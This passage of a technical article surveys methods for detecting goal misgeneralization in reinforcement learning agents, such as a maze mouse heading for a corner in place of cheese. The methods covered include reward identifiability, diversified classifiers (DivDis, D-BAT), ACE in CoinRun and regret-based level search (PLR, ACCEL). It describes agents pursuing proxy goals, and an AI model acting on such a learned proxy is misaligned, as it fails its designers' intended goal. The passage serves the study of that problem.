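and the two sides are equal only for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ(s) is the value of the state under R₂. The best actions must achieve this value, while other actions can fall short by any amount. For example, a penalty for bumping into walls changes the reward function but not the mouse's best routes.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how someone will use the result. Skalse and colleagues call an application tolerant of ambiguity if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer there. Suppose the cheese is always on the dish in deployment too, but can be anywhere in the maze. The cheese and dish goals then lead to the same behaviour, and only the corner goal differs. The cheese and dish goals have a combined probability of 2/3 and the corner goal has 1/3, so the ambiguity that matters is 0.92 bits instead of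 1.58. The designer needs to know the deployment levels as well as the training levels to calculate this figure.

Differences between reward functions that are harmless in training can also matter after a small change in deployment. Suppose a step forward from a certain square always succeeds in training. Two reward functions could give completely different rewards for slipping sideways from that square without affecting the mouse's best policy. If the floor is slippery in deployment, the best route may differ between them. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally for rewards that depend on where an action leads. Reward functions that were equivalent in training can give an action any expected reward wherever the probabilities of its outcomes change.

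### Choosing levels that narrow the set

Varying the environment can remove much of this ambiguity. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent always takes the shortest route to square x. It might care only about x, or also value square y, though less, which can lie along the way. Moving the walls distinguishes between these explanations. In one new maze, the agent prefers y if reaching x takes at least 11 steps and reaching y takes at most four, which also gives some idea of the squares' relative values.

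An observer with full control over where actions lead can measure these values by binary search. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. For every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error.

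Most designers have less control, so Amin and Singh also consider choosing from a fixed collection of environments. Their greedy method picks the environment that will remove the most volume in the worst case, observes the agent and repeats. They prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest 0. With a single maze, even the best of 100 candidates left an error of more than 5 in the estimated value of some square.

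A designer could use the same rule to choose training levels. In the eight-goal example, adding a maze with the cheese and dish together in the middle would rule out the corner and leave 1 bit of ambiguity. Adding a maze with the cheese and dish in separate places, both away from the corner, would leave none.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, in the best case, an observer can recover an agent's reward function up to a constant by watching the agent act in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. The result applies to agents that choose partly at random but take better actions more often, so the frequencies reveal how much better one action is than another.

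These methods work because the same states appear in every environment, so evidence from one environment applies to the next. If each maze layout has its own states, the training mazes don't constrain rewards in a new maze. Skalse and colleagues point out that when the reachable states in two environments are very different, what a learner infers depends mostly on its inductive bias. The designer must therefore describe goals through features that all the mazes share, such as cheese, dishes and corners. The choice of features determines which proxies can be counted, so it partly replaces the missing list of proxies.

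### Models trained to disagree

A designer can also use neural networks to generate the alternatives. Lee and colleagues developed a method called DivDis for classifiers whose training data fit more than one rule. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a network could learn to recognise either the animals or the backgrounds.

DivDis trains one network with several output heads, each of which gives its own answer. All the heads must label the training photographs correctly. On a second set of photographs without labels, which might include cows on sand, training makes the heads' answers as independent as possible by minimizing the mutual information between them. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because one head could disagree with another on every new photograph by reversing its answers, while still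 relying on the same feature. A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the most accurate head is kept.

In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. On new images that mixed the pairs, DivDis identified the vehicle more than 75% of the time, while existing methods did no better than guessing (50%).

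Training several networks separately revealed the alternatives much less well than DivDis did. In a test where each type of bird always appeared on a matching background during training, DivDis was 82.4% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Networks trained separately tend to favour the same simple feature, as the CoinRun agents did, so their agreement can hide ambiguity that DivDis would reveal.

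Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a related method called D-BAT. It trains one model normally, then trains a second to fit the same data while disagreeing with the first on new examples. For two classes, the penalty for agreement on a new example is:

−log[p₁ × (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁) × p₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the first class. The expression in brackets is the chance that they would give different labels if each drew a label at random from its own probabilities.

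The reasoning behind D-BAT suggests a measure of ambiguity that doesn't require knowing the proxies. The measure is the greatest disagreement on new data between the first model and any rule that fits the training data. If the correct rule is among those that fit, the model's error rate on new data can't exceed this disagreement. For example, if no rule that fits disagrees with the model on more than 5% of new examples, the model is wrong on at most 5%.

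In practice, the disagreement between two trained models might not provide this limit. It would be too low if training failed to find the rule that disagreed most. It could also be very high regardless of the data, because a flexible network can fit the training examples and still give almost any labels to new ones. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves that rules can disagree widely without any of them being accurate. For n new examples with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 rules that all fit the training data, with any two agreeing on at most half of the new examples and none right on more than half.

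The method also affects the amount of disagreement. DivDis trains its heads to give independent answers, so with two equally common classes they would ideally agree half the time. D-BAT trains its models to disagree on every new example. Benoit and colleagues found that D-BAT did best when a known shortcut gave the wrong answer on every unlabelled example, and DivDis when it did so on half of them. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the shortcut was right on every unlabelled example, neither method could separate it from the correct rule.

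The choice of network also affected accuracy. With the same training data and one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT achieved 89% accuracy with a simple fully connected network and 57% with a convolutional one. With another set of unlabelled images, the fully connected network scored 55% and the convolutional one 77%. Training more models didn't improve the best result on the bird photographs, where the best D-BAT model scored 57.1% whether the researchers trained two, three, four or five models.

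A single disagreement score is therefore hard to interpret. A designer could instead compare the scores for two training distributions, keeping the network, the method and the unlabelled levels the same. If disagreement fell after the designer added new kinds of training levels, that would suggest the new levels had removed some ambiguity. No study seems to have tested this on agents.

### Two possible rewards in CoinRun

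Another difficulty in applying these methods to reinforcement learning is that agents can disagree about actions without disagreeing about goals. For example, two agents may take different actions on the way to the same coin. One solution is to generate different reward functions and compare those instead.

*CoinRun*, the 2023 paper in which an ordinary agent got 59% of randomly placed coins, used a diversification algorithm called ACE in this way. ACE first learned from ordinary levels which situations earned reward. An agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right, received no reward, and recorded its first 50 steps in each level. ACE used this data to produce two reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

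An agent trained to maximize the average of the two reward functions got the coin in 65.42% of new levels. The researchers could also show a person two images, one that scored highly under each reward function, and ask which was right. After the person chose the coin, further training with the corresponding reward function raised the success rate to 71.70%.

This is encouraging because the person only had to recognise the right goal, which is easier than thinking of the proxy in advance. But the researchers already knew the proxy and provided levels that separated it from the coin. The paper also doesn't report how much the two reward functions disagreed. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how ACE arrived at the two functions, so it's hard to judge whether ACE would find an unexpected proxy in another game.

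### Searching for high regret

An agent that harmfully pursues a proxy must have high regret in some level, whatever the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore study training methods that search for such levels. The ideal version is called minimax expected regret:

minimize over policies π: the maximum over level distributions Λ of G(π; Λ)

G(π; Λ) is the policy's expected regret on the intended goal when levels come from Λ. For each policy, an adversary chooses the distribution with the highest expected regret, and training looks for the policy that minimizes this maximum. In the two-place maze with α = 1%, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an expected regret of 0.01 in ordinary training. The adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, raising the mouse's expected regret to 1.

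Their Theorem 2 shows that if training finds a policy whose worst-case expected regret is within ε of the lowest possible, that policy's expected return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. This holds for any proxy and any deployment distribution over the levels available to the adversary.

The trained policy's regret in deployment can't exceed its worst-case regret, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution. A policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of 0. That is the lowest possible value, so the trained policy's regret is at most ε everywhere.

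With ε = 0.02, the agent would lose at most 0.02 in deployment. Ordinary training with the same tolerance could return a policy that loses more than 0.45, as in the earlier example for Theorem 1. But the two tolerances are not equally easy to achieve, since the first applies to the worst levels and the second to an average. If the adversary fails to find the worst levels, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's shortfall. If the agent can't see everything about the level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee must allow for it.

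### PLR⊥ and ACCEL

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical methods. One of them, robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥), keeps a store of levels. In some rounds, it draws new levels from the training distribution, estimates the current agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only in the other rounds, on levels from the store, and the method updates their regret estimates.

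ACCEL also makes random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited levels that have high estimated regret. In the main experiments, these edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL could make many variations of a distinguishing level, but it had to draw the first one from the training distribution.

The researchers estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return reached in that level so far during training. For comparison, they also calculated the best possible return exactly, which is feasible in small mazes but not in most real tasks.

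The methods selected distinguishing levels more often than those levels appeared in the training distribution, with one exception in keys and chests. The paper shows the size of the increase only in graphs. In the corner maze, ordinary training needed an α of about 10% to avoid misgeneralization, while every regret-based method avoided it at 1%, and some at lower values. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. PLR⊥ with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

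The searches found fewer distinguishing levels at lower values of α, and in the main experiments neither method could find any at α = 0. In a separate experiment, ACCEL's edits could create distinguishing levels, and ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even at α = 0. A training distribution that leaves the goal exactly ambiguous is therefore less of a problem if the search can create levels outside it.

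### When the estimate hides the problem

In the keys-and-chests environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The researchers attribute this to biased estimates. Distinguishing levels have many keys but few chests, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. If training never produces a high return, the estimate doesn't show that one is possible.

Invented figures illustrate the effect. They give the number of chests opened, without discounting. The agent can open at most three chests in either level because each chest uses up a key.

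| Level | Best possible | Best achieved so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The search would keep the first level and discard the second, even though the agent's true regret is four times as high in the second. ACCEL could then worsen the problem by filling its store with edited copies of the first kind of level. The problem was probably milder in the cheese mazes because a mouse that moves partly at random will sometimes find the cheese.

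Other ways of scoring levels have similar weaknesses. Because exact regret is impractical in complex environments, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, which is p(1 − p) for a level that the agent solves with probability p, and is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. A mouse that always goes to the corner never solves levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels score 0. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a general problem for solvable levels that the agent currently always fails.

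The same paper discusses PAIRED, which estimates regret by training a second agent and comparing the two agents' returns. This requires much more computation, and the estimate is poor if the second agent doesn't learn well. For goal misgeneralization, another risk is that the second agent learns the same proxy. If both mice go to the corner, their returns are equal and the estimated regret is 0.

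*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimate of regret that doesn't require the agent to have achieved a high return. It uses the agent's value function, which predicts future reward from each state. Suppose the agent reaches a state with a predicted return of 0.8 but ends the episode with nothing. A better policy could presumably have earned 0.8 from there. If the value function is exact and actions have predictable results, the estimate is a lower limit on regret.

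In their experiments, this estimate identified difficult levels better than earlier estimates did, including rare mazes where the agent needed a key to open a door blocking its path. But a learned value function can overestimate the achievable return and so give high scores to unsolvable levels. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to 0 for any level that the agent has never solved. That rule would also give a score of 0 to every maze in which a mouse consistently ignored the cheese. Several of these estimates thus fail when the agent follows the proxy so reliably that it never earns the intended reward by accident.

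### Using regret as a measure

A designer could measure how badly the agent has resolved the ambiguity, without naming any proxy, by using the highest regret that a search finds. If an extensive search with accurate estimates never finds a regret above 0.02, the agent probably does well on the intended goal throughout the levels searched. If it finds a regret of 0.9, the agent is failing on at least one level.

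High regret can also come from incompetence, so someone would need to examine how the agent behaves in the levels the search found. This could help the designer identify the proxy, and a behavioural probe could then measure how often the agent follows it.

The highest regret found is only a lower bound on the true maximum, because the search may have missed worse levels. It also describes one particular agent, like the result of a behavioural probe, so the designer can't calculate it before training.

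The designer would learn little from only searching, before training, for a policy that does well in the training levels and badly in others. If those other levels never appear in training, such a policy almost always exists, because a policy can do anything in them. As with Benoit and colleagues' flexible networks, the designer would also need some assumption about which policies the learner is likely to find.

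### Goals that remain hidden

A count misses any proxy outside its space of goals. Suppose the top-left corner is always a dead end in the training mazes, and the mouse has learned to look for dead ends. The eight goals don't include finding dead ends, so the count would still give 1.58 bits. DivDis and D-BAT might find this proxy, but only if the unlabelled mazes separate dead ends from cheese and the network readily learns to recognise dead ends.

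A regret search needs a correct reward in the levels it finds, though it doesn't need a space of goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the agent can train in those levels. In the code-labelling example from Friedl and colleagues, developers could collect code with faults too subtle for their engineer to notice. Two models might label that code differently, which would reveal some ambiguity, but the engineer couldn't tell which was right. A regret search that relied on the engineer's labels would find no regret in a model that had learned to predict those labels.

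Some situations may be impossible to create before deployment. Suppose a mouse goes for the cheese in grey mazes and the corner in red ones, but the level generator and the edits can only produce grey walls. Its regret is 0 in every maze that the search can reach, and models trained to disagree would have no red mazes on which to differ. A count that included wall colour would add 3 bits of ambiguity for the eight possible targets in red mazes, whether the mouse went for the corner or the cheese in them.
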